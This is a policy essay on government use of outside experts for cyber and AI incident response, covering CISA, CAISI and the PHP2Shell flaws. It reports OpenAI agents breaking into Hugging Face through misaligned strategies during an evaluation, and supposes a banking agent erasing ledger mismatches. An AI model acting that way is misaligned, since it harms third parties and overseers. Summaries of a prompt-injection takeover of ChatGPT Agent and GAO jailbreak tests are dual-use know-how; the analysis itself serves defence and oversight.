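The investigators who spent six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack worked for nonprofits, not the government. American cybersecurity officials have relied on outsiders in a similar way since 2021. Companies have helped CISA plan for attacks and respond to them, and industry experts sat on a board that investigated the worst ones. These outsiders were good at finding and fixing flaws, and in one case they exposed a powerful company's mistakes. But the officials could not make companies cooperate, and a new administration ended part of the arrangement in a day.

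### Companies in CISA's planning

In August 2021 CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies and government agencies plan for cyberattacks and respond to them together. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Verizon and the security firm CrowdStrike. Membership was voluntary, and the company experts who took part remained employees of their companies.

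Four months later, the flaw in the Log4j logging program became public. On 11 December 2021 CISA announced that it had formed a group of senior leaders from the collaborative to share what they knew about how far the flaw had spread and who was exploiting it. CISA needed their help because cloud and security companies can watch attacks on millions of customers' machines, while CISA sees little beyond federal networks. Defenders also had to work out which products contained Log4j. CISA kept a public list, which vendors and volunteers helped expand to about 2,800 products within a month.

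The following July, a federal review board said it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It is hard to say how much the collaborative helped, because the companies would have patched their own products anyway and many early attackers only wanted to use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Complaints about the collaborative increased as it grew. Some outside experts stopped taking part and blamed poor management. In 2024 CISA's advisory committee recommended that the agency focus the collaborative on operational work and clarify who could join and why.

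One problem is that CISA has little authority over other agencies or companies. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that CISA is the national coordinator in a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies. Companies don't have to cooperate either, outside a few regulated areas and national emergencies. The paper recommends giving CISA more authority and building a physical operations centre where agencies could work together, because a large AI-enabled attack might disrupt the networks they would otherwise use to communicate. That would help agencies coordinate, but a company could still decline to send anyone.

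### Investigating Microsoft with industry's help

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied Log4j. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and it started work in February 2022 with 15 part-time members, some from government and the rest from companies and research groups. A Homeland Security official chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair.

Members with a conflict of interest had to recuse themselves. When the board investigated Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors, Adkins stepped aside and Dmitri Alperovitch became acting deputy chair. Alperovitch had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had left it in 2020. Recusal can address conflicts involving a member's current employer, but it does much less about past employers, old friendships and future job prospects, and nearly every expert in a small field has some of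 these.

The Microsoft case began in 2023, when hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016. They used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in, and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, with the help of detailed logs that it paid Microsoft extra for.

In April 2024 the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 the company had said publicly that the hackers probably found the key in a file recording a system crash, but it had no such file containing the key. It corrected this account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

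This is the best evidence in the cybersecurity record for borrowing experts to investigate a company. The board's members knew enough to doubt a plausible technical explanation from Microsoft, one of the government's biggest suppliers, and they said so publicly. But Microsoft had chosen to cooperate, and the board couldn't have subpoenaed documents or witnesses if it had refused. Congress did not act on a 2023 request from the Department of Homeland Security to give the board that power. The board also didn't always examine the hardest cases. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it never reviewed that attack.

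On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. Without its members, the board had no permanent investigators to finish the work. Egan and Nie's proposed board for AI-enabled attacks would have subpoena power, but it would also need career staff to outlast a change of government.

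Recusals would cause more trouble in AI. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and many of the people who understand those models work for one of them, used to, or own shares in one. If a board for AI incidents had to exclude everyone with a tie to the company under investigation or to a rival, it might have few members left who could follow the evidence. It would probably have to draw more on universities, national laboratories and retired engineers, some of whom would need time to catch up.

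### A third fewer people at CISA

CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 employees. The Department of Homeland Security put the number at 2,540 in its government shutdown plan that September and at 2,341 in a plan from early 2026. The agency had lost nearly a third of its staff in about a year through buyouts, early retirements, dismissals and resignations. The administration had proposed in its 2026 budget to cut CISA's funded positions from 3,732 to 2,649, saying the agency had strayed from its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure.

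Some of the cuts directly affected partnerships with industry. The collaborative lost many of its contractors in mid-2025, and that October, staff in the division that manages CISA's relationships with industry received layoff notices. Congress soon cancelled layoffs made during that autumn's shutdown, but many experienced people had already left. Nobody has published a measure of the damage, such as the number of companies that stopped calling. Still, a partnership with industry needs officials who know which engineer to phone, can tell a useful tip from a sales pitch, and can pass the tip to someone who will act on it. Borrowed experts can't easily do this for an agency because they are the people the agency is trying to reach.

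In August 2026 a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) quotes Jessica Maksimov, the report's co-author, arguing that CISA already manages eight other sectors and knows how to handle problems that cross between industries. A designation would give developers free help with incident response and real-time threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former senior Homeland Security official, predicted a fight over who would lead. CISA's legal mission is a good reason to choose it, but the agency would need to rebuild its staff first.

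### Rehearsing for an AI incident

CISA had started to prepare for AI incidents before the cuts. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises through the collaborative, in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia and in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. In total, about 150 people from companies, federal agencies and foreign governments took part and talked through multi-stage attacks on AI systems. The September exercise concerned an incident in the financial sector and, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, also tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were starting to use AI.

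CISA published the playbook in January 2025, and following it is voluntary. CISA asks a company that suffers or discovers an attack to report what happened, how it noticed, which AI system and model were involved, how the attacker worked, what harm resulted, and what the company has done so far. The company also marks how widely CISA may share each piece of information. CISA can then compare the report with others, warn possible victims, and bring in other agencies.

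The playbook would have helped the five banks if an attacker had hidden an instruction in a payment reference. It covers security incidents, so it would have been little help if the agent had malfunctioned without an attacker. CISA lists only two exercises, both held before the escapes of summer 2026. It publishes the scenarios, so a bank could run the exercises with its own software suppliers. But much of the value of an exercise comes from meeting the people one would call in a real incident, and many of CISA's staff have since left.

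The AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved much of the preparation to NIST, which was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, practices and equipment that incident response teams use, such as "fly-away kits", the portable gear a team takes to a victim's site. The plan also called for changes to CISA's response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their AI chiefs and CAISI during an incident. The visible results so far are NIST's May workshop and the voluntary practices published in October. These provide useful guidance, but the five banks would also need responders on site with the equipment.

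### What CAISI can do itself

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of government. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with developers in 2026. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that falls out with the government could stop taking part.

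A small expert team can still do a lot with that access. In 2025 CAISI's staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operated a web browser for its user. They found two security flaws that looked harmless because of OpenAI's other protections. They combined the flaws with a prompt injection and got past those protections about half the time, which let them take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's own engineers had missed the attack, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

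CAISI has had perhaps a few dozen staff to do such work. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a tenth of what the Great American AI Act would have authorised annually. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) ask whether CAISI could review every model that might be waiting in a 90-day window, and cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Its staff would also have to leave those reviews in an emergency.

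Government can get around part of this shortage by borrowing experts from its own agencies. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members came from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce includes ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. A weapons physicist can judge better than most AI engineers whether a model's answer about nuclear material is dangerous, and has no stake in the developer. But the taskforce was set up for research and testing, and its members have other jobs. Before an incident, somebody would have to agree with their employers on which of them could leave their regular work for a week.

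### Relying on Anthropic during a dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued.

That spring Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public. According to CSIS, the company offered the US government and more than 150 companies $100 million in credits to try the model through Project Glasswing. The government was still in dispute with Anthropic but had good reason to want its help, because the model could find security flaws in federal systems before someone else did.

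On 20 May the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to warn that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing regime. They argue that government would still be involved in AI without the order, but officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

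Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, now Executive Order 14409. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises its main instructions, which include the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle and new directives to strengthen civilian agencies' defences. Under the order, the NSA is to develop a classified test of new models' hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government gets 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners". Industry had objected to the 90 days allowed in an earlier plan.

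Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or say when anyone else will get the model. The order asks agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The article warns that large developers and the White House could use this to restrict the best models to a favoured group, to the disadvantage of smaller firms. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that know most about how to test a model would help decide who may sell or use one.

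Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that choosing partners lets officials pick winners and losers, but think the security benefits are worth it. They may be right about a short review, since officials can't prepare for a model they have never seen. But the government could borrow the developers' technical knowledge without letting them help write the rules on access. It could publish its criteria for partners and ask universities, smaller firms and hospitals to comment.

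When the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models that June, it was also relying on the company to volunteer its models for testing by CAISI. Anthropic later told the government about the visa forms, so the dispute did not end its cooperation. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had publicly favoured government testing for years, and a company that thought the testing pointless might have reacted differently.

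In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups, and that it does not include CISA. CISA had spent years building relationships with those operators and had run the only AI incident exercises of their kind. The White House asked Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, to design the reporting process for developers. Michael presumably knows the industry well, but an Anthropic engineer might hesitate to report a near-miss through a process designed by the company's main opponent in government.

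### The PHP emergency

Two weeks later a real emergency arose, though in ordinary software. Two flaws in PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, leaked before their planned disclosure. The flaws, which security researchers called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server.

PHP's developers had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP might leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could show how to exploit this. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions, and the small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on one. The work stalled and restarted for months, and the foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers,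 called the delay "a structural failure".

In 2026 OpenAI gave open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models through a programme called Patch the Planet. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent another method of attack on 24 August. PHP's developers then worked on the fix full time, and eventually around the clock. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) considers the search in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can work together.

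The secrecy failed on 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* identifies one source as a forum user who did not know about the embargo. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. On the morning of 21 October, Chainguard, which had received the fix early to prepare its customers, released software containing it before everyone else. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. The foundation published its patches that day.

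| Task | Companies, nonprofits and volunteers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaws | A PHP developer saw signs in 2024; Calif, OpenAI and Wiz proved the danger in 2026 | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first signs |
| Writing the fix | PHP's security team and staff paid by the foundation | None reported |
| Coordinating the release | The PHP Foundation, with distributors that received the fix early | None reported |
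| Warning users | PHP, security companies and the press | CISA, the NSA, Britain's NCSC and other national agencies |
| Spotting attacks | Security companies and independent researchers | CISA confirmed exploitation on 26 October |
| Protecting public services | Hosting and cloud companies | Agencies patched their sites or took them offline |

Governments reacted quickly to the news. Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) reports that Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish authorities took sites offline. The Dutch cybersecurity agency and Oxford's city council temporarily closed their own websites, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026). The NSA (2026) advised anyone who could not update immediately to disconnect the affected system, and said it was looking for hackers who might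 use the flaws. An intelligence agency may be able to see hackers preparing to do so when no company can.

The public evidence of attacks came mostly from outside government. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches were out. CISA said in its first alert, on 21 October, that it had not yet observed any exploitation (Hale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). On 24 October Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attackers running 35 commands on decoy servers. Karimi published the evidence and warned that the decoys' setup made the attack easier. Two days later CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them. The entries did not name victims or describe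 the evidence (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that the agency would not answer questions about what it had seen. CISA may have had secret evidence that it couldn't share, but its rules count a failed attempt as exploitation, so the listing did not tell a hospital whether the attack worked. Private experts weren't always reliable either. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, both large security companies, said that attacks had succeeded and then withdrew the claims. An agency with enough analysts could have helped by checking such claims publicly, as Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Expel, did with Karimi's.

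It is still hard to say whether governments overreacted. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) describes growing scrutiny of the security community because the attacks it had warned of were slow to appear. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was closer to mass hysteria. Taking a council website offline for a day does little harm compared with a break-in, though suspending a country's online services does more. The danger also continued after the first patch. In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

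Government's most useful contribution may have been the German money for the 2024 audit. A government gets more from maintainers in an emergency if it was already paying for them. Volunteers and a small nonprofit maintained software that much of the world's public administration depended on, and they had too few people to repair a flaw they already suspected. The foundation said that without its funding, several developers could not have worked on the fix full time. It has also had to handle more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July.

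Governments could also have contributed knowledge of their own systems. Greig found it unclear how many federal systems used PHP. Outside experts can't supply this knowledge, because only the agencies know what they run. Likewise, if an AI developer withdraws a faulty model, officials will want to know immediately which benefits offices, hospitals and air traffic systems depend on it. Compiling that list takes clerks and procurement officers more than AI researchers, and agencies could start now.

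PHP was an easy case in one way, because officials could safely let the PHP Foundation run the response. Nobody suspected it of hiding the flaws to protect a product launch, and it published an unflattering account of its own mistakes. A frontier AI developer in the same position might be facing lawsuits and a possible order to withdraw its model, so officials would need to check what it told them. After the PHP release, Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, called for a new playbook shared by maintainers, researchers, companies and governments. For AI, that playbook should also specify who takes over if the company coordinating the response comes under investigation.

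### Hiring, borrowing and testing from outside

Governments have several ways to get expertise, and each creates a different conflict of interest.

Britain's NCSC has borrowed staff from companies through Industry 100 since 2017. They work part time, often for a day a week or less, and their employers keep paying their salaries. The NCSC gets current expertise at almost no cost, and the companies learn how officials think about threats. Because secondees still depend on their employers for promotion, it would be unwise to let them investigate those employers or read competitors' confidential reports. Secondments suit exercises, general warnings and advice on how systems work. An AI incident desk could also use secondees to explain technical details to officials, such as having a bank's engineer tell them which ledger to trust.

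Governments can also pay more to hire experts. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's counterpart to CAISI, has offered technical staff up to £145,000 a year, far above normal civil service pay, and has a budget of about £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested Mythos and found that it succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. CSIS used that figure to explain the danger to American readers, so people outside the company could rely on a public body's measurement instead of the developer's own.

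Higher pay doesn't remove conflicts of interest. A recruit may own shares in a former employer or hope to return there, and developers can still pay several times as much. Governments can require staff to sell shares and can temporarily bar them from taking jobs with companies they have tested, but if the bar lasts too long, good people won't apply. The money also has to reach the right people. In 2025 Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had spent more than $138 million on bonuses meant to keep cybersecurity experts, and that about 240 recipients did not qualify.

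Governments can also place their own evaluators inside companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, but working alongside company staff makes regulatory capture more likely. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept supervisors inside large banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and a review it commissioned in 2009 found that they had been too deferential to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant. AI evaluators should probably move more often, perhaps every year or two, because models change faster than reactors. They should also work in pairs and report to a manager outside the company.

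Testing a model without telling its developer avoids that closeness. In spring 2026 the GAO secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and found that all four gave information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, despite their safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the GAO asked outside experts to check the results. The companies said they had improved their products since the tests, and Anthropic disputed how the GAO compared the models.

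The GAO works for Congress and has nothing to gain from a developer's success, so this is the most independent of the four approaches. It also reveals the least, because a secret tester has only an ordinary customer's access and can't see unreleased models, internal logs or the reasons a safeguard failed. The GAO published its findings in November, months after the tests, which is too slow to be much help in an emergency. Its tests would work best as a regular check on what companies and embedded evaluators tell the government.

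In the case of the five banks, officials could safely borrow most of the people they need on the first night. The developer's engineers could search for the fault, a secondee from another bank could help restore the ledgers, and a national laboratory could lend computing power. But the person who decides whether to order the model offline should work for the government. So should at least two or three analysts who can read the developer's logs and tell that person when the company's explanation doesn't match them. CAISI could employ such a team for a small part of the budget proposed in the Great American AI Act. The team would have to exist before the incident, because hiring and security clearances can take months.

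## How far does the cybersecurity record carry over to AI?

The cybersecurity record comes from ordinary software, where an outsider can often find a flaw, the maker can repair it, and other people can check the repair. AI models differ on each of these points. Some of these differences make cybersecurity's lessons more useful, while others make a lesson impossible to apply.

| Feature | Ordinary software | AI models | Effect on the cybersecurity lesson |
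|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find the fault | Outsiders can often take the program apart | Outsiders can see what a closed model does, but the developer holds the weights and logs | Inviting outside reports: just as strong. Relying on outsiders to confirm the cause: weaker |
| What a fix is | A patch to specific code | Retraining, filters or tighter permissions, which may only make the fault rarer | Publishing once a fix exists: weaker, and void if there is never a full fix |
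| How long diagnosis takes | Varies, but engineers can trace a path through the code | Often weeks, while the system may still be acting | Preparing before an incident: stronger |
| How many firms matter | Thousands | A handful of frontier developers, with many businesses building on their models | Knowing whom to call: stronger. Staying independent of them: weaker |
| Whether the maker can withdraw it | Rarely, since users must install each patch | Yes for a hosted model, no for open weights | Chasing users to install patches: void for hosted models. Preparing for unpatched copies: stronger for open weights |

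### Outsiders see the symptoms

Hugging Face noticed the attack of July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and a day later the company found that its agents had carried out the attack.

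Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events during the attack, according to The Record. But its first notice, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, said the model behind the attack was "still not known". A victim's logs show what an agent did on the victim's machines, but not whose agent it was or why it did it.

Someone studying a flaw in PHP can download the code, find the faulty lines and prove the cause to anybody, but with a closed model they can prove only that it misbehaves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to find the cause: logs of the agent's activity, including its written reasoning; documents about the system and access to it; and information about the tools it used. Public incident records rarely contain any of this, so the paper recommends that developers and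 the businesses that deploy agents keep it and hand it over on request.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. OpenAI's own report also left out the prompt it had given the agents. The investigators were free to reach their own conclusions about the material, which OpenAI had chosen.

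Reports from outsiders are still valuable. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool had got worse. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its own tests did not reproduce the problem at first, and users who sent specific examples made the repair possible. Nobody can list in advance everything a model might do wrong, so AI developers need a public address for reports at least as much as software companies do.

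### A fix may only lower the odds

In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, warns against treating prompt injection as the same problem. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything in front of it, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

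Blocking known phrases does little good, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C prefers limits that ordinary software enforces, and recommends that a model have no more privileges than a person has while it processes that person's text. A stranger who writes a payment reference can't edit a bank's ledger, so an agent that has just read the reference shouldn't be able to either. This rule would make the reconciliation agent less useful, since its job is to read references and correct entries. The bank could let the agent propose corrections and have a clerk approve them.

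Malfunctions can be just as hard to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless one, in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit had also spread to responses that didn't use the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model was already in training and picked up the habit too. OpenAI suppressed it in its coding tool with a written instruction, and published a command that lets users remove that instruction.

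Repairs to AI models are also harder to verify. Microsoft points out that a defect in code gives the same bad output for the same input, so one test can prove that a patch works, while a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. Testers therefore have to run many trials and estimate a failure rate. If they see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs leave room for a failure rate of nearly 3%, which is high for an agent that edits thousands of ledger entries a night. Attackers will also look for cases the testers didn't try.

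Coordinated disclosure is harder when a flaw cannot be fully patched. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline works mainly by pressuring a vendor to finish a patch. If no full patch is possible, publishing a working jailbreak on day 45 mostly helps attackers. A coordinator could instead publish how often the attack still succeeds and which permissions customers should remove, while withholding the text of the attack.

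### Containment before diagnosis

In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a talk for In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) concludes that an organisation needs a short-term containment plan before it deploys an AI system. It can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime.

Anthropic's trouble with its coding tool supports the estimate. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and fixed the last fault on 20 April. Three separate changes were responsible, each affecting different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, even though they had all the code and logs and the bug was in ordinary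 software around the model. An outside government team would probably not have been quicker.

Ordinary software can take even longer. Two years passed between the first signs of the PHP flaw and proof of the danger. But an agent can go on acting while people argue about the cause. Brennen lists things to settle beforehand, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce a fault, how to preserve evidence, and when to keep watching a system instead of stopping it. The five banks might plan to revoke the agent's permission to edit the ledger at the first unexplained change, copy its logs before anyone restarts it, and have clerks reconcile accounts by hand until further notice. A banking supervisor could demand such a plan today without knowing how the model works.

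Slow diagnosis also strengthens the case for requiring a fuller report after a 24-hour notice, which can rarely give the cause.

### A handful of developers

CISA's rule on cyber incidents could cover more than 300,000 organisations. Frontier AI has so few developers that the official responsible for it could list all their night-time phone numbers on one page. The relationships that CISA spent years building, and then partly lost, would take much less effort to build with these developers.

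Agencies would also find it harder to stay independent of frontier AI developers. There are only a handful of them, so an agency that offends one loses a large part of its information, whereas an agency that offends a software company can still learn from hundreds of others. Officials also have few other companies' explanations to check a developer's against.

Few companies develop the models, but thousands of businesses build products on them, and a fault may lie in the product. Anthropic's three faults didn't affect businesses that used its models directly through its programming interface. If the bank vendor's own software had caused the ledger errors, the official's page of phone numbers would have been little help. The cybersecurity record, including its evidence in favour of industry groups whose members run similar systems, applies almost unchanged to businesses that build products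 on the models.

### Which models a developer can withdraw

The hospitals that WannaCry hit had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. Hosted AI models avoid this delay because the developer can change them for all customers at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased model involved, according to Fortune (2026). For hosted models, officials can therefore focus on who depends on the model rather than who has installed the repair.

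Open weights are worse than unpatched software in that someone who uses a model to do harm has good reason to keep the old copy, while most people who run old software would prefer the safe version. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. A few companies ran identifiable fleets under government permits, so regulators could reach the company responsible. No comparable company controlled deepfake tools, and people had copied them thousands of times before any government took an interest.

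Abraham and colleagues estimate that deepfake risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. The estimate is rough because it relies on news reports and uses the popularity of software projects to approximate how many people use them. A TikTok policy of August 2020 preceded a significant fall in the estimated risk, but later international declarations and laws did not. If that pattern is real, officials facing a dangerous open model should go first to the platforms through which the harm reaches people.

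Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the request because the logs contained attack code. The team used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A government response team should have an open-weight model ready in case it meets the same problem.

### Why companies share attacks more readily than failures

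Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor 2026), presented at NIST's May workshop, calls AI security "commercially simpler" than accidents and malfunctions. Companies under attack have a common enemy, and each gains when another warns it. Accidents and malfunctions involve what McGregor calls "the duality of safety data and product liability": the record of a failure helps engineers build a safer product, but it also helps anyone who sues the company.

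McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a person suing over a defective product must prove harm and can demand the company's internal documents. A detailed, honest account of what went wrong is the most useful document for engineers, and the plaintiff's lawyers want it too. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor hoped in 2018 that companies would add their own incidents to a shared record, and thinks fear of liability is a large part of why they haven't.

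Suppose an attacker caused the failure at the five banks by hiding an instruction in a payment reference. The developer can send the instruction to its rivals, who can test their own models against it that afternoon. The banks may still sue, arguing that the developer knew about prompt injection and sold the agent anyway. But the useful part of the warning is about what the attacker did, so the developer can share it and say very little about its own decisions.

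Now suppose that training had rewarded the agent for making mismatches disappear. Other developers would learn almost nothing from the warning unless it explained what the developer had rewarded, which test would have caught the problem, and whether anybody noticed before release. But those details could also help the banks prove negligence.

Developers sometimes publish frank accounts of their own failures, as OpenAI did with its goblins and Anthropic with its coding faults. Those failures injured nobody, so the companies risked little by being candid. The Hugging Face attack is harder for McGregor's argument to explain, because it had damaged another company and OpenAI still published a 37-page report, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The report changed the diagnosis from mainly a security issue to models using misaligned strategies on hard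 tasks. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public. McGregor's argument is stronger for failures that nobody outside the company has seen.

OpenAI's change of diagnosis also shows a problem with the 2015 Act, which protects reports of attacks but probably not reports of most malfunctions. Because of this gap, a developer's lawyers would have an incentive to call every ambiguous event an attack for as long as possible. Congress could remove that incentive by protecting any report a company sends in good faith, whatever the cause turns out to be.

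McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, where they already have experience and companies are more likely to cooperate, and to add other harms later. Misuse could be included early, because getting a hosted model to do something its safeguards should refuse is arguably a security incident. Starting with security is politically sensible, but it could give a badly incomplete picture of what goes wrong. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis in which 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents involved no attacker, though the share may be quite different now because those incidents all predate ChatGPT.

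McGregor's advice to companies is more troubling. It would have in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing liability. That should get faults fixed, but it could also leave investigators with a list of requirements and no account of what happened. A legal duty to keep the original logs would limit this loss of evidence.

### What aviation does differently

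On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports.

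Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year. Analysts remove identifying details before publishing anything. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. McGregor wants the AI field to adopt the same blameless culture. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a voluntary federal hub modelled partly on NASA's system. Turri suggests an anonymous channel alongside a mandatory federal repository.

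For near-misses, this is a better approach than threat sharing because it is meant for people who have seen their own organization make a mistake. An engineer who noticed during testing that the agent erased mismatches could have told a neutral body months before the banks lost their ledgers. But anonymity would be hard to protect. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, while only one developer trained the AI model and perhaps five people saw the test. Removing enough detail to protect the engineer might remove the lesson too. The approach is better suited to businesses that use AI. There are thousands of banks, and a clerk could describe an agent's near-miss without anyone guessing which bank it was.

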